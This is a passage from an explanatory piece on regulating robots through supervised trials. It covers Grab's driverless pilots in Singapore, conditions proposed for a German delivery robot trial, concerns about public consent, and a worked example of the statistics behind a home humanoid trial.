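Regulators can also let a few robots work under supervision and base the rules on what they learn. Singapore does this in its Punggol district, where the ride-hailing company Grab is piloting driverless vehicles and delivery robots. Grab's technology chief told MLex's summit that the company tests in simulation and with a few robots before running hundreds, because "a long tail of issues" could still emerge.

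The conditions proposed for the German delivery robot trial were cautious. According to Thiel and colleagues, those for automated driving included a companion who held a driving licence and wore a high-visibility vest, a red flag on the robot and a record of its driving data. The robots were not to operate in darkness, fog or snow.

The most serious objection to trials in public places is that passers-by have not agreed to take part. Trials can also drift into permanent use, much as Britain's delivery robots spread from city to city without national rules. Some trials also serve another purpose, and Fiorillo says China has told state-owned companies to open their facilities as "real-world training spaces" for humanoids, as part of a programme with deployment targets. Officials with targets to meet may be slow to end a trial that is going badly.

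A trial therefore needs an end date, published results and somebody independent who can stop it. A regulator might begin by letting humanoids do laundry and dishes in 300 volunteers' homes, with visitors told about the robot and every intervention reported along with the model version. If each robot worked two hours a day, together they would work 219,000 hours in a year. If nobody was seriously hurt and the model stayed the same, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate of serious injuries was below one per 73,000 hours. Engineers require a much lower failure rate from an emergency stop, but the regulator would know much more about these robots than any regulator does now.
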